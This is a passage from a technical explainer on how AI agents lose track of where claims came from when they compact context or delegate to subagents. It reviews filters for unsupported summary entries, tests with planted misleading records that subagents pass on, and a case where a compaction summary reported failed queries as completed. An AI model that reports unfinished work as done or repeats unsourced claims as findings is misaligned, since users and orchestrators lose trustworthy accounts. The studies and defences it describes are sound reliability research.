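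The figure of 29 out of 35 has some weaknesses. The runs are not independent, since nine of the 15 rewritten constraints came from variants of a single task. If each combination of scenario and failure pattern is counted once, 15 of 19 cases followed a summary entry. Language models did the tracing, although a second, independent round agreed with the first in all 44 runs on whether the action carried out an entry. Most importantly, Min and Chen traced only failures. Agents in successful runs presumably follow their summaries too, so the figure shows how the errors reached the agent's actions but not how much an unsupported entry raises the chance of failure.

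In a smaller comparison, a user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The log recorded each habit as yes or no, so the right change was to set meditation to no. In all three runs, the compactor recorded an unsupported decision to omit meditation. The agent deleted the line in two runs and got the task right in the third. An unsupported entry seems to make a mistake more likely, but not certain.

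Agents may act on such entries partly because a fluent summary leaves no visible gap. *CliffCompaction* (2026) compares compaction methods on software bug fixes, using the model Kimi K2.7 and a window of 16,000 tokens. Without compaction, the agent reread files about 10.9 times per task. Methods that only discarded tool outputs added 3.8 to 5.0 rereads, while summaries added 2.35. Summarisation was also the only method after which the agent opened fewer new files. The paper attributes this to the plausible paraphrase, which seems to discourage the agent from returning to the source. But a good summary would also reduce rereading, and the counts alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

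### Deleting entries that have no source

Min and Chen's remedy is a filter called Source-Judged Compaction, which runs after the compactor and before the agent sees the summary. In the notation used for compaction earlier, the compactor first writes a candidate summary from the fixed prompt P, the previous summary Mₜ₋₁, the older messages Hₜ and the recent messages Rₜ. The filter then works as follows:

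1. The program splits the candidate summary into entries, one for each bullet point, and remembers the heading of each.
2. For each entry, it searches the tool outputs for matching words. It takes the three best passages of 300 characters, expands each to a surrounding chunk of up to 2,000 characters, and pools the results for all entries into one set of evidence, Eₜ.
3. It sends Jev a single request with all the entries, the evidence, P, Rₜ and Mₜ₋₁. Jev returns a probability pₖ that entry k contains information from a tool output or the previous summary.
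4. The program keeps entry k if pₖ ≥ 0.5 and deletes it otherwise. It removes whole entries and never rewrites the ones it keeps.
5. The remaining entries become the new summary Mₜ, which goes to the agent and to the next compaction.

The filter can only keep or delete entries, so it can't introduce errors by rewording them. It also runs at every compaction, which is necessary if the compactor keeps writing new unsupported entries. Deletion is a blunt method, and the program could instead keep a plan and label it as written by the compactor.

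Min and Chen tested the filter on 168 AppWorld tasks that were not part of the audit and on 95 tasks from OfficeBench, which covers work with documents, spreadsheets and email. They used two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3, each as both agent and compactor, and ran every task three times. Their main measure is the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs:

| Method | AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 |
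|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compaction | 78.6% | 73.8% | 75.8% | 72.6% |
| OpenClaw summary with filter | 73.2% | 62.5% | 73.7% | 76.8% |
| OpenClaw summary | 64.3% | 55.4% | 68.4% | 74.7% |
| Fast-Jev | 61.9% | 35.1% | 61.1% | 66.3% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 61.3% | 48.8% | 68.4% | 63.2% |
| Most recent history only | 45.2% | 45.2% | 54.7% | 55.8% |
| LLMLingua | 29.2% | 26.8% | 46.3% | 47.4% |

LLMLingua and its successor delete individual tokens that a small model rates as unimportant. Fast-Jev uses the same judge as the filter, but uses it to choose which raw tool calls and results to keep. Its weaker performance suggests the gain doesn't come simply from using Jev.

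The filter improved on the plain OpenClaw summary in all four settings, by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. On AppWorld with GPT-5.6 Luna, it recovered about three-fifths of the loss from compaction. The largest gains came on difficult tasks. With the same model, the share rose from 39.7% to 52.4% on AppWorld's hardest tasks, and from 41.9% to 54.8% on OfficeBench tasks involving three applications.

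Some of the gains are small. The 2.1-point gain on OfficeBench with MiniMax-M3 amounts to two tasks out of 95, and the average success rate in that setting fell from 84.2% to 83.2%. Compaction did no measurable harm there, so the filter had little to repair.

The filter's judge cost only about $1.20 to $1.50 per 1,000 tasks. The agent and compactor together used 1.3% to 8.0% fewer tokens than with plain summaries, because the filter shortened each summary.

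### What the filter removes

The filter removed 13–21% of all entries. Depending on the setting, it kept 84–93% of decisions and at least 93% of identifiers, but only 28–65% of open to-dos and 2–13% of pending user asks. The threshold made little difference because Jev gave most entries a probability near 0 or 1.

Since most unsupported entries are correct, the filter mostly deletes true entries. This can still help because the user's task remains in the context. Deleting the compactor's restatement of the task removes only a copy if the restatement was correct, and sends the agent back to the original if it was wrong. In the habit-log case, Jev gave the entry about meditation a probability of 0.15. After the filter deleted it, the agent read the user's own wording and succeeded in all three runs.

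It is less clear that the gain comes from judging sources. By the reconstruction above, about two-thirds of the decisions and to-dos that Jev rejects do have a source, so the filter may work partly by removing plans in general, whether or not they have a source. Telling the compactor to leave out to-dos and user asks would be a simpler way to do that, but the baselines don't include this. GPT-5.6 Luna solved ten AppWorld tasks in every run with the filter but failed each of them at least twice without it. Min and Chen could trace the failure to an unsupported entry in only four of those tasks.

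Min and Chen also tested the compactor as its own judge. On AppWorld with GPT-5.6 Luna, this gave the best result of all compaction methods, 75.6%, but in the other three settings it did worse than no filter. The compactor was also less consistent. When sent the same 40 requests five times, it changed its answer on 8.6% of entries, compared with 2.1% for Jev.

The filter sometimes deletes information the agent needs. In one AppWorld task, it deleted the compactor's note that a text message should go only to newly registered recipients. GPT-5.6 Luna inferred the restriction again from the task instruction, but MiniMax-M3 didn't and failed in two of three runs.

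This problem would be worse in a longer conversation. In both benchmarks the user gives one instruction at the start, which the program never compacts. In the supplier review, the user may have said "Do not contact the supplier" an hour into the session. The ban would be in a user message that the program is about to delete, and the filter doesn't count such messages as a source, so it would probably treat the compactor's note of the ban as unsupported and remove it. Min and Chen acknowledge that the filter would need to count earlier user messages as a source in this setting, which they didn't test. A separate register like the one Wang and colleagues built would be one way to protect such instructions.

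The small windows are another reason for caution. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) compared five compaction methods on three benchmarks of long research and programming tasks, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. No method consistently beat the default, in which the model summarises its own history. The comparison doesn't include Min and Chen's filter, but it suggests that the choice of method may matter less for strong models on realistic tasks than it does at 4,096 tokens. Task scores also don't reflect washed claims that have no effect on task performance.

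*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also checks summaries, but against what the agent does next. The agent continues with its full history while the compactor writes the summary in parallel, so the summary can't influence the steps it is checked against. Accuracy on coding and web-browsing tasks rose by up to 8.8 percentage points. This approach should be good at finding omissions that matter for the next few steps, whereas Min and Chen's filter can't find omissions at all.

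Checks of either kind seem to be rare in products. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, found only one, Gemini CLI, that validates its own compaction. OpenClaw's safeguard mode does check that all five headings are present, that the identifiers are preserved and that the user's task comes first. These checks cover only form, so a summary full of invented to-dos could pass them.

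### A real source with the wrong status

An entry can have a real source and still mislead. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which a Claude Code user ran a script that sent a series of queries to an outside service. The script was supposed to save all the answers to a file at the end. The first two queries appeared to succeed, and their results showed up in the terminal. Then a timeout killed the script before it could save anything, and it returned exit code 143, which means it had received a signal to terminate.

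Claude Code then compacted the session, and the summary listed both queries as completed, along with values from the answers. A new session, running on a different version of the model, treated them as confirmed results, as did a separate Claude chat when the user mentioned them there. When the user finally opened the output file, it contained only 11 failed attempts. The paper doesn't explain how these attempts got into the file if the script had died before writing to it, so they may come from another run.

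In this case the values did come from a tool output, but the summary lost their evidential status because it omitted the exit code that marked the output as incomplete. Min and Chen's filter would probably have kept the entry, because it checks whether the information came from a tool output, and it did. The four failures in their study that followed a supported entry are similar, since a filter based on sources can't remove an entry whose source is real.

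The case is one user's observation from a single session. The paper also mentions three other errors from the same two days, including a database synchronisation that had silently failed for 20 days, but as described, none of them depends on a summary. The author calls the failure reproducible and gives steps for repeating it, but reports no repeated trials. It is also unclear whether the compactor ever received the exit code.

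The author proposes that the program store each command's exit code with its output. If the code isn't zero, the program should either check the claimed results against the saved files or mark them as unconfirmed in the summary. The program then wouldn't have to rely on the compactor to preserve the exit code.

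## What is lost when a subagent reports to an orchestrator?

An orchestrator sees only the subagent's report and never has the history behind it, whereas an agent that compacts its context shortens a history it built up itself. A source label can also be lost at two points in delegation, when the orchestrator writes the subagent's instructions and when the subagent writes its report.

### One delegation, step by step

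Suppose the agent reviewing supplier payments runs in Claude Code and wants to know whether the September invoices are genuine. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* and Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, two guides in its documentation, described the procedure as follows in November 2026:

1. The orchestrator writes a brief. It calls a tool named Agent and passes it a text such as "Find out whether this supplier's September invoices are genuine."
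2. Claude Code starts a subagent with a fresh message list. The list holds the subagent's own system prompt, the brief, the tool definitions and usually the project's instruction files. It leaves out the orchestrator's system prompt, conversation and tool results.
3. The subagent searches and reads. Its tool calls and their results stay in its own list.
4. The subagent writes a final message, and only this message goes back.
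5. Claude Code scans the message for text that imitates its own control messages or mentions permission settings. It also adds a header that identifies the text as subagent output without the user's authority.
6. The orchestrator reads the report and may summarise it again for the user.

A label can disappear in the first step, when the orchestrator briefs the subagent. The user's ban on contacting the supplier is in the orchestrator's conversation, so the subagent learns of it only if the orchestrator copies it into the brief. Otherwise, a subagent with email access could write to the supplier and ask for proof of delivery.

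Claims can also lose their source when an orchestrator delegates a task. An orchestrator that has read the anonymous email might ask a subagent to "collect evidence on the fake invoices". The subagent can't know that "fake" is an allegation. If it repeats the word in its report, the orchestrator gets its own assumption back as a finding.

Claude Code can avoid this problem by starting a fork, a subagent that begins with a copy of the whole conversation. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, is weak evidence that Codex does something similar by default. A copied history helps the subagent understand its task, but it doesn't improve the report. Like Claude Code's other subagents, a fork returns only its final message.

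A subagent's report used to be the tool result of the Agent call. Claude Code now runs subagents in the background by default, so the call immediately returns the status "async_launched" and the orchestrator carries on. The report arrives in a later turn, inside a notification that Claude Code marks as an automated event. If the orchestrator waits for the subagent, the report is still the tool result.

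A figure from a ledger, an anonymous allegation and the subagent's own guess arrive in one message with one label, "subagent output". The label shows the orchestrator that no line of the report is an order from the user, but not which line came from the ledger.

Claude Code does label some incomplete output. If a subagent reaches its limit on the number of turns, Claude Code marks the output as partial. If a server error cuts the subagent off, the orchestrator gets the unfinished text with a note about the error. The software adds these labels itself, so they don't depend on the subagent to report the problem accurately. But they describe only the run as a whole. If one ledger query timed out during an otherwise successful run, the orchestrator gets that information only if the subagent includes it in its report.

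Codex works similarly. OpenAI says one advantage of subagents is that they return summaries instead of raw intermediate output, because test logs and search notes can make the main conversation less reliable. Codex waits for all the results it requested and then writes one combined answer, so the user reads a summary of summaries, but can open a subagent's thread to inspect the work.

Whether a Codex subagent's report names its sources seems to depend mainly on the subagent's instructions. OpenAI's documentation includes a sample subagent instructed to "cite files and symbols" and another instructed to return links or exact references when available. Without such an instruction, the model decides whether to include sources.

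The May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Subagents* describes an experimental feature in which Codex starts one subagent per row of a table and requires each to return fields the user defined in advance. In OpenAI's example, each row describes one software component, and the fields are its path, the risk, a summary and a follow-up. The exported table also has columns for the row's identifier, its status and the last error. This way, each finding stays attached to the file it concerns, and a failed subagent leaves a visible error. The user could add a field for the source, but the model would still have to fill it in correctly.

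### What stays in the subagent's context

The orchestrator knows what it asked, and with Claude Code's built-in search subagent, called Explore, it also chooses how thorough the search should be. It doesn't know what the subagent encountered along the way. In the supplier review, that could include the following:

| What the subagent saw | Example | What the orchestrator can't tell from the report |
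|---|---|---|
| Sources it rejected | It opened six documents and used two | Whether the other four were irrelevant or pointed the other way |
| Conflicts between sources | The ledger shows no purchase order, but an archive index lists one | That there was a conflict, if the report gives only one version |
| Exact wording | "I have heard that the invoices are fake" | Whether the sender claimed to know or was passing on a rumour |
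| How a source looked | An unsigned email, or a web page made of copied paragraphs and advertisements | Whether to trust the source as much as a company record |
| Searches that failed | A query to the delivery log timed out | Whether "no record of delivery" means an empty log or an unread one |

Rejected sources and conflicts between sources are harder to recover than other details a subagent leaves out. If the report names an email as its source, the orchestrator can open the email and check the wording. But if the subagent read six documents and cites only two, the orchestrator can't learn from the report that the other four exist.

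Human testers of Anthropic's research agents noticed that early versions consistently chose content farms (websites built mainly to rank highly in search engines) over academic papers and personal blogs. Anthropic then added guidance on source quality to the prompts. An orchestrator would have had trouble noticing the pattern, because a sentence from a content farm can be as fluent and specific as one from a paper.

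Delegation is meant to keep most of what subagents read out of the orchestrator's context window, which would otherwise soon fill up. But a web address or message number for each claim would take little space, as would a line such as "one source disagrees".

The orchestrator can sometimes get missing details from a subagent after it reports. Claude Code returns an identifier with a finished subagent's report, and the orchestrator can use it to resume the subagent with its full history. However, Explore and Plan, the two built-in subagents that specialise in research, run only once and return no identifier, so the orchestrator has to repeat the search to check one of their reports.

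### Anthropic's Research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) documents an early design, used in Claude's Research feature, which answers broad questions by searching the web and a user's connected documents. In the June 2025 version, a lead agent planned the work and saved the plan outside its context window, because the system would truncate the conversation once it passed 200,000 tokens. It then started subagents, typically three to five at once. Each ran its own searches, judged the results and returned condensed findings. The lead agent combined these findings and decided whether it needed more.

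Anthropic instructed the lead agent to write briefs that gave each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. An early brief, "research the semiconductor shortage", was too vague. One subagent researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

Anthropic compares the loss of information between agents to a "game of telephone". To reduce it, Anthropic recommended that subagents save certain outputs in external storage and pass the lead agent only a reference. This suits code, reports and data visualisations, which the lead agent would otherwise copy or rewrite in full. It removes one rewriting step, but the saved file is still the subagent's own work. If the subagent wrote "the invoices are fake" without mentioning the email, the file contains the same unsourced claim.

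In the last step, once the lead agent had enough information, the system passed the findings to a separate citation agent. This agent used the documents and the finished report to work out where each citation belonged. Anthropic writes that this ensures proper attribution of all claims. Since the citation agent had the documents, it could in principle find the original email behind a claim that had lost its source label.

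The citation agent started only after the lead agent had weighed the findings, so its citations helped the user but came too late for the lead agent's judgement. It also looked for passages that matched a finished claim, and a matching passage may not be where the claim came from. Suppose the lead agent took "the invoices are fake" from a subagent's guess, and the citation agent then found the anonymous email. The citation would look correct, even though the claim came from the guess. In database terms, the citation agent reconstructs where-provenance after the fact.

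In an internal Anthropic test, a system with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 working alone, especially on questions that split into many independent searches. Anthropic had a language model grade the outputs on five criteria, including factual accuracy (whether the claims match the sources) and citation accuracy (whether the cited sources match the claims). Anthropic gives no separate score for either, so attribution could have worsened even though overall performance improved.

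Anthropic's approach to delegation has changed since 2025, when the lead agent waited for each group of subagents to finish and couldn't redirect them in the meantime. Anthropic's newer documentation covers a different product, Claude Code, which now runs subagents in the background and labels their reports as subagent output. Subagents can also start their own subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation, so a finding from the lowest layer may go through three reports before it reaches the main agent.

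### Three reports of one email

When several subagents report the same thing, an orchestrator can reasonably become more confident if they used different sources. If they all read the same email, their agreement is false corroboration, which the orchestrator can't recognise without source labels.

The size of the error follows from Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability. In its odds form, the rule is:

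odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the agent starts with a 10% probability that the invoices are fake, or odds of 1 to 9. An anonymous allegation is weak evidence, so suppose its likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%.

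Now suppose three subagents each report the allegation, and the orchestrator treats the reports as independent. It multiplies the odds by 3 for each report, or by 27 in total, which gives odds of 27 to 9 and a 75% probability of fraud. That figure rests on a single email that should have prompted a closer look.

Only the first multiplication is valid. Once the email exists, a subagent that reads it will report the allegation whether or not the invoices are fake. The second and third reports are equally probable in both cases, so they have a likelihood ratio of 1 and add no evidence. They can make the orchestrator more confident that the first subagent read the email correctly, but no number of them can raise the probability that the invoices are fake above 25%. An orchestrator that counted ten such reports as independent would calculate a probability above 99.9%.

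Distrusting all agreement would also be a mistake. If the three reports came from independent sources, such as an email, a warehouse employee and a bank record, and each had a likelihood ratio of 3, then 75% would be correct. Without labels, the orchestrator sees three similar sentences in both cases and can't tell whether the answer is 25% or 75%.

The labels also have to go back far enough to show when sources share an origin. If one subagent cites the email, another cites a blog post based on it, and a third cites a news article based on the blog post, the three reports name different sources that are not independent.

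Anthropic found that subagents with vague briefs sometimes ran identical searches. Subagents that run on the same model probably also tend to choose similar search terms and trust similar pages. The calculation shows how large the mistake could be, but not how often orchestrators make it. A capable model might treat similar wording in three reports as a sign of a common source.

### Whether a warning sign survives the report

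In the NeurIPS workshop paper *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) measured how often a report preserves a sign that a source is doubtful. They created a store of files about fictional people and events and wrote 180 questions, each with two possible answers. They also planted misleading records, which lacked provenance details that the genuine ones had. The genuine records stayed in the store, so the right answer was always available.

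The orchestrator either searched the files itself or had to rely on a subagent's report. In Claude Code, the orchestrator was Claude Opus 5 and the subagent was the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex, the larger model was GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller one was GPT-5.6 Terra. With one type of planted record in Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 noted the missing provenance in 180 of 180 runs when it read the files itself. When Claude Haiku 4.5 read them, it mentioned the missing provenance in its report in only 96 of 180 runs.

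Wrong answers increased as well. In the table, type A is the record behind those figures and type B is a second one. Each number is out of 180 questions:

| Product and type of record | Orchestrator reads | Smaller model works alone | Orchestrator uses smaller subagent | Orchestrator uses subagent on its own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, type A | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, type B | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
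| Codex, type B | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

The last column is a control in which the subagent ran on the same model as the orchestrator. The number of errors stayed at zero or one, so delegation alone does not cause the wrong answers. In another control, the orchestrator delegated to the smaller model, but the store contained no planted records, and neither product gave a wrong answer in 180 questions. Wang and Mannby conclude that a system of agents is about as reliable as its weakest reader.

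Both controls count wrong answers and don't measure whether the reports preserved the warning sign. A subagent on the stronger model may have recognised the planted record, dismissed it and reported the right answer. The orchestrator would then have answered correctly even if the report never mentioned the doubtful record. Label loss between two equally strong models could therefore be common without affecting the number of wrong answers.

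The smaller subagent's figure of 96 out of 180 doesn't separate two failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 may not have noticed that provenance was missing, or it may have noticed and left that out of its report. Only the second is strictly label loss. Haiku chose the wrong answer for 136 of the 180 questions when it worked alone, so failure to notice probably explains a good part of the difference.

The link between the missing sign and the wrong answers is also uncertain. With type A, the orchestrator was wrong in 22% of the runs where the report kept the sign (21 of 96) and 64% of the runs where it didn't (54 of 84). With type B, reports omitted the sign even more often (125 of 180), but the orchestrator was wrong in only 13% of those runs (16 of 125), compared with 7% of the runs where the report kept the sign (4 of 55), a difference that could easily be chance.

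Wang and Mannby call their analysis associational because they didn't control what the subagent included. A subagent fooled by a planted record would tend both to omit the warning and to report the wrong answer, so the omission may not have caused the errors. The orchestrator also made 21 errors after a complete report, so the warning often didn't protect it. Claude Opus 5 made only one error when it read the same record itself.

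How the report arrives also seems to matter. Wang and Mannby delivered the same false report either as a subagent's tool result or as a message from another agent of equal rank. Orchestrators adopted it in 102 of 120 cases when it came as a tool result and in 18 of 39 when it came as a message. The two groups differ a lot in size, so the exact gap is unreliable, but it fits with how readily models usually accept what their tools return.

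Orchestrators also did less checking after they delegated. With type A, Claude Opus 5 averaged 6.3 turns with tool calls when it read the files itself and 3.2 when it used a subagent. Wang and Mannby hypothesize that a finished report removes the occasion to look at the evidence, but they didn't test what happens when the orchestrator has to check one original record. Consistent with their hypothesis, the effect didn't appear in a code repository, where one search was enough to check a claim.

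In a simulated chain of three agents, one agent misled a second, which then reported to a third that had no access to the source. When the second agent had accepted the error, the third repeated it in 751 of 757 cases, including with strong models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5. When the third agent received the original source along with the report, it made no errors in 780 cases.

Simple precautions also helped outside the simulation. Wang and Mannby compared them in groups of 40 runs. Without any precaution, 15 answers were wrong. The number fell to 3 with a verification step that required a quotation from the original record, to 1 with a step that only warned that the store might be unreliable, and to 0 when the orchestrator was instructed to read the record itself. The groups are too small to rank these precautions.

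The effect of delegation depends on the kind of record. With one type of planted record, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 172 wrong answers out of 180 when it read the files itself, so delegation had little room to make it worse. With records that lacked the warning signs, Claude Code was wrong 175 times without delegation and 173 times with it. Delegation therefore matters when the evidence contains a warning sign that the orchestrator would have caught but the subagent leaves out of its report. Wang and Mannby also found that when they repeated a measurement on the same question, the two results disagreed 13% of the time.

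The test also exaggerates the role of smaller subagents in ordinary use. Wang and Mannby describe a cheaper subagent as the default in both products, but both have moved away from smaller models. According to the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, Explore stopped always running on Haiku with version 2.1.198 of Claude Code and now generally uses the main conversation's model. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Subagents* described how Codex could choose a smaller model for quick searches if the user hadn't specified one. By September, subagents inherited the orchestrator's model unless the user or the settings chose another.

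Using cheaper subagents is still common advice, however. Anthropic suggests Haiku to control costs, and OpenAI recommends GPT-5.6 Terra for reading and searching, the pairing Wang and Mannby tested. In their Claude Code runs, the orchestrator also had no tools for reading files, whereas in normal use it could open a file if a report seemed odd.

### Accuracy without planted records

Two of Wang and Mannby's controls give some evidence about delegation when nobody has tampered with the sources. Neither product made an error in 180 questions when the store had no planted records, and the third agent in the simulated chain gave no wrong answers in 780 cases when the second agent was honest. One or two reports apparently preserve straightforward facts very well.

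These conditions were easy because each question had a definite answer in a short passage and the orchestrator had to choose between two names. A research report contains many claims, and its sources often disagree or express doubt. The scoring also covers only the answer, so a system could get every name right even if it dropped "according to an anonymous email" and stated the claim as fact.

A third control suggests that access to the source matters even when nobody contradicts the agent. In this simulation, a model answered a question correctly from a passage and then had to answer the same question without the passage. Claude Opus 4.6 switched to the wrong answer in 25 of 180 cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 45, while GPT-5.5 never did. An orchestrator that answers from a subagent's report also cannot check its answer against the source, and unlike these models, it never saw the source.

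## Can a later step recover a source that a summary dropped?

An agent that reads an unsourced summary or subagent report can sometimes work out where a claim came from. For example, an invoice number probably came from the ledger. But if two sources would have produced exactly the same text and the originals are gone, no model can tell which one the text came from.

### Two histories, one note

Suppose the supplier review could have gone in two ways. In history A, an unsigned email alleges that the September invoices are fake. In history B, the company's auditors have compared the invoices with the delivery records and entered in the ledger that they are fake. In both cases the compactor writes "The September invoices are fake", the rest of the summary is the same, and the program deletes the older messages. In the notation for compaction:

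C(P, Mₜ₋₁, A, Rₜ) = C(P, Mₜ₋₁, B, Rₜ) = Mₜ

The agent's next step depends only on P, Mₜ and Rₜ, which are identical in the two cases. So the agent takes the same step in both or, if the model picks its replies at random, any given step has the same probability in both. A stronger model couldn't tell the cases apart either, because it would read the same text.

The agent can still guess. If 70% of such sentences come from emails and 30% from audits, its best strategy is to always assume an email, which will be right 70% of the time. But any fixed policy will cause errors. An agent that treats every unlabelled claim as a rumour will ignore audit findings, and one that treats every unlabelled claim as a finding will accuse suppliers based on anonymous emails.

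Compactors may rarely write identical text for different sources, but knowing a compactor's habits helps a later step only where those habits left a difference in the text. Suppose that a compactor adds "allegedly" to 60% of the claims it takes from emails and never to claims from the ledger. Of 100 claims, 70 come from emails, and 42 of those have the word. An agent that knows this habit can identify the source of those 42 with certainty. The other 58 consist of 28 claims from emails and 30 from the ledger, so the best guess for them is right only about 52% of the time. Overall accuracy rises from 70%, which the agent would get by always guessing "email", to 72%.

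### Where the argument stops

The argument requires both identical text and no access to the original, but a later step often does have access. The Claude Code user whose summary listed unfinished queries as completed found the error by opening the output file. An orchestrator can resume some subagents and ask them what they read. Some compaction methods also keep the user's messages or the latest turns word for word, so a labelled copy of a claim in the summary may appear a few messages later.

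The agent could also query the ledger again. It would then learn whether the September invoices have purchase orders, which may be all it needs, although it still wouldn't know where the sentence in the summary came from. This doesn't work for instructions, because the agent can't tell from the company's records whether the user said "Do not contact the supplier" or the agent itself once thought that would be wise.

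All these remedies depend on the agent having some reason to look, and "The September invoices are fake" doesn't give it one.

### A test with grammar that forces a choice

Miao, Zhu and Jiang (2026), in *Provenance Loss and Repair in Multilingual Compaction*, tested a case in which different originals lead to the same note, using details that some languages require but English leaves open. In Spanish, an exhausted man is "agotado" and an exhausted woman is "agotada". Mandarin has different words for an older and a younger brother, and for a mother's mother (waipo) and a father's mother (nainai). A model that translates "my grandmother" into Mandarin has to pick a side of the family or find a wording that avoids specifying one.

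They wrote 300 pairs of short English messages to a support or scheduling desk. The two messages in a pair differ in one detail. In one pair, for example, Taylor Lin writes "I was exhausted" in both messages, but only one signature includes "she/her". A hundred pairs test gender in Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese. The other 200 are for Mandarin, with half testing the relative age of siblings and half testing which side of the family a relative is on.

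Miao and colleagues tested five open-weight models, three from the Qwen3.5 family and two from the Gemma-4 family, ranging in size from 4 to 31 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A model translated each English message, and the program kept the translation as a note and deleted the original. The same model then had to either answer a question from the note alone, with "not stated" as one of the options, or write a three-sentence handover email in English.

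The two main measures are recall, the share of stated details that the model recovered, and precision, the share of the model's assertions that were correct. The table gives recall for the five models together.

| What the model could read | Recall in questions | Recall in handover emails |
|---|---|---|
| Original message, no note | 90.0% | 85.5% |
| Original message and note | 95.4% | 77.6% |
| Note only (the main test) | 34.2% | 23.6% |
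| Note followed by three unrelated exchanges | 29.6% | 12.1% |
| Results of a search through stored notes | 33.0% | 19.9% |
| Two-sentence summary of the message and its note | 13.1% | 12.3% |
| One note for a conversation of six turns | 1.3% | 5.7% |

Once the original was gone, the models lost nearly two-thirds of the details that users had stated. In the question task, they mostly treated the Spanish ending as ordinary grammar and answered "not stated", so precision stayed at 89.8%. The handover emails had no "not stated" option, and precision there fell to 62.1%, partly because the models wrote "he" or "she" about people who had never said which applied.

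Compressing further did more damage than adding distractions. A second summary removed most of the remaining cues, and condensing a whole conversation into a single note removed almost all of them, though this last result comes from only 60 pairs. Searching the stored notes didn't help, because they no longer contained the detail.

When the message hadn't stated a detail, the compactors still guessed one specific form in 52.5% of notes, including 74% of the notes on gender and 78% of those on siblings. They guessed the side of the family in only 5% of notes, because Mandarin has generic words that don't specify it. But they used the same generic words for 132 of 180 relatives whom the user had explicitly placed on the father's side, and the later turn recovered the fact from only 7 of those 132 notes. Much as in the supplier example, a stated detail and an unstated one ended up as the same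 word.

In a separate probe of 40 items, models assigned about 21 percentage points more probability to whichever form the note contained when the original was deleted. The 31-billion-parameter model was no more resistant to this effect than the smallest one. A control with Japanese supports the grammatical explanation. Japanese honorifics can mark seniority but don't have to, and the compactors added seniority in only 14.5% of notes.

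The drop to 34% doesn't measure indistinguishability alone, since some notes did contain the detail and the model dismissed it. The messages are also synthetic, and gender or family side is simpler than the source of a claim. But the structure is the same, and in some languages the resemblance is closer. Turkish, for example, has different past-tense verb endings for events the speaker witnessed and events the speaker heard about or inferred. A compactor that summarised an English history in Turkish would have to choose an ending for each past event, whether or not the history made the source clear. Miao and colleagues didn't test this case.

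### Marking the gap before the original goes

The repair that Miao and colleagues propose has three parts, and two of them happen while the original still exists.

1. **A writing rule.** The compactor checks whether the message states the detail. If it does, the note uses one form ("agotada"). If it doesn't, the note keeps both ("agotado/a").
2. **A check before deletion.** The program tests whether the message supports each single form and replaces unsupported ones with the paired form.
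3. **A reading rule.** The later turn treats a paired form as "not stated" and a single form as a fact from the user.

The check has to separate what the message contributed from what the model would have written anyway, for example because it associates the name Taylor with women. It uses four probabilities:

Δ = (1/k) × [ ln( P(Z | S) / P(Z | S₀) ) − ln( P(Z′ | S) / P(Z′ | S₀) ) ]

Z is the note, and Z′ is the same note with every form swapped for its opposite. S is the original message, S₀ is the message with its body blanked out but the sender's name and ticket number left in, and k is the number of forms swapped. The first logarithm measures how much the body of the message raises the probability of Z, and the second measures the same for Z′. Influences that don't depend on the body, such as the sender's name, cancel out.

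If the body makes the note with "agotada" 12 times as probable and the note with "agotado" twice as probable, Δ is ln 6, or about 1.8. If the body makes both notes 10 times as probable, Δ is 0. The program keeps a single form only when Δ is at least 1, so the body must raise the probability of the written form at least about 2.7 times as much as that of the other form.

F1, a combined score for precision and recall, rose on every model, by 9 to 53 points in the question task and by 12 to 40 points in the handover emails. The results for Gemma-4-31B on the question task illustrate why the writing rule matters:

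| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary notes | 98.6% | 23.7% |
| Ordinary notes, reading rule only | 73.4% | 80.0% |
| Full repair | 99.6% | 84.7% |

With only the reading rule, which told it to trust single forms, the model recovered far more of the stated details but also accepted the compactor's guesses. The argument implies this trade-off for any rule applied after the original is gone. Precision and recall were both high only when the compactor had written different notes for different messages.

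The method worked worst with the smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B. Even with the writing rule, the model chose a single form in 53.7% of notes where the message had stated nothing, barely fewer than the 58.3% without the rule. The check reduced this to 20.7%, but the reading rule led the model to trust the labels on the remaining guesses and present them as facts. In the question task, it asserted an unstated detail in 27.0% of cases, compared with 2.3% with ordinary notes and no rules. Miao and colleagues therefore recommend the reading rule only with compactors that rarely leave such guesses in the note.

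The other models lost some facts because they were too cautious. With the full set of instructions, compactors left out the single form for 25.3% of the details that users had stated. Without worked examples in the prompt, this rose to 47.1%. Notes written with only a one-sentence instruction to keep unstated details ambiguous scored worse than ordinary notes on four of the five models.

The repair adds little time: about 13 milliseconds per note for the writing rule, and 91 milliseconds for the check on each of the 41% of notes that needed it. It would be harder to apply to sources in general, because the check works from a short list of opposite forms and there is no comparable list of alternatives to "the ledger shows". The check also needs a model that reports the probability of a given text, a feature companies don't always offer for their proprietary models.

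### Five hops

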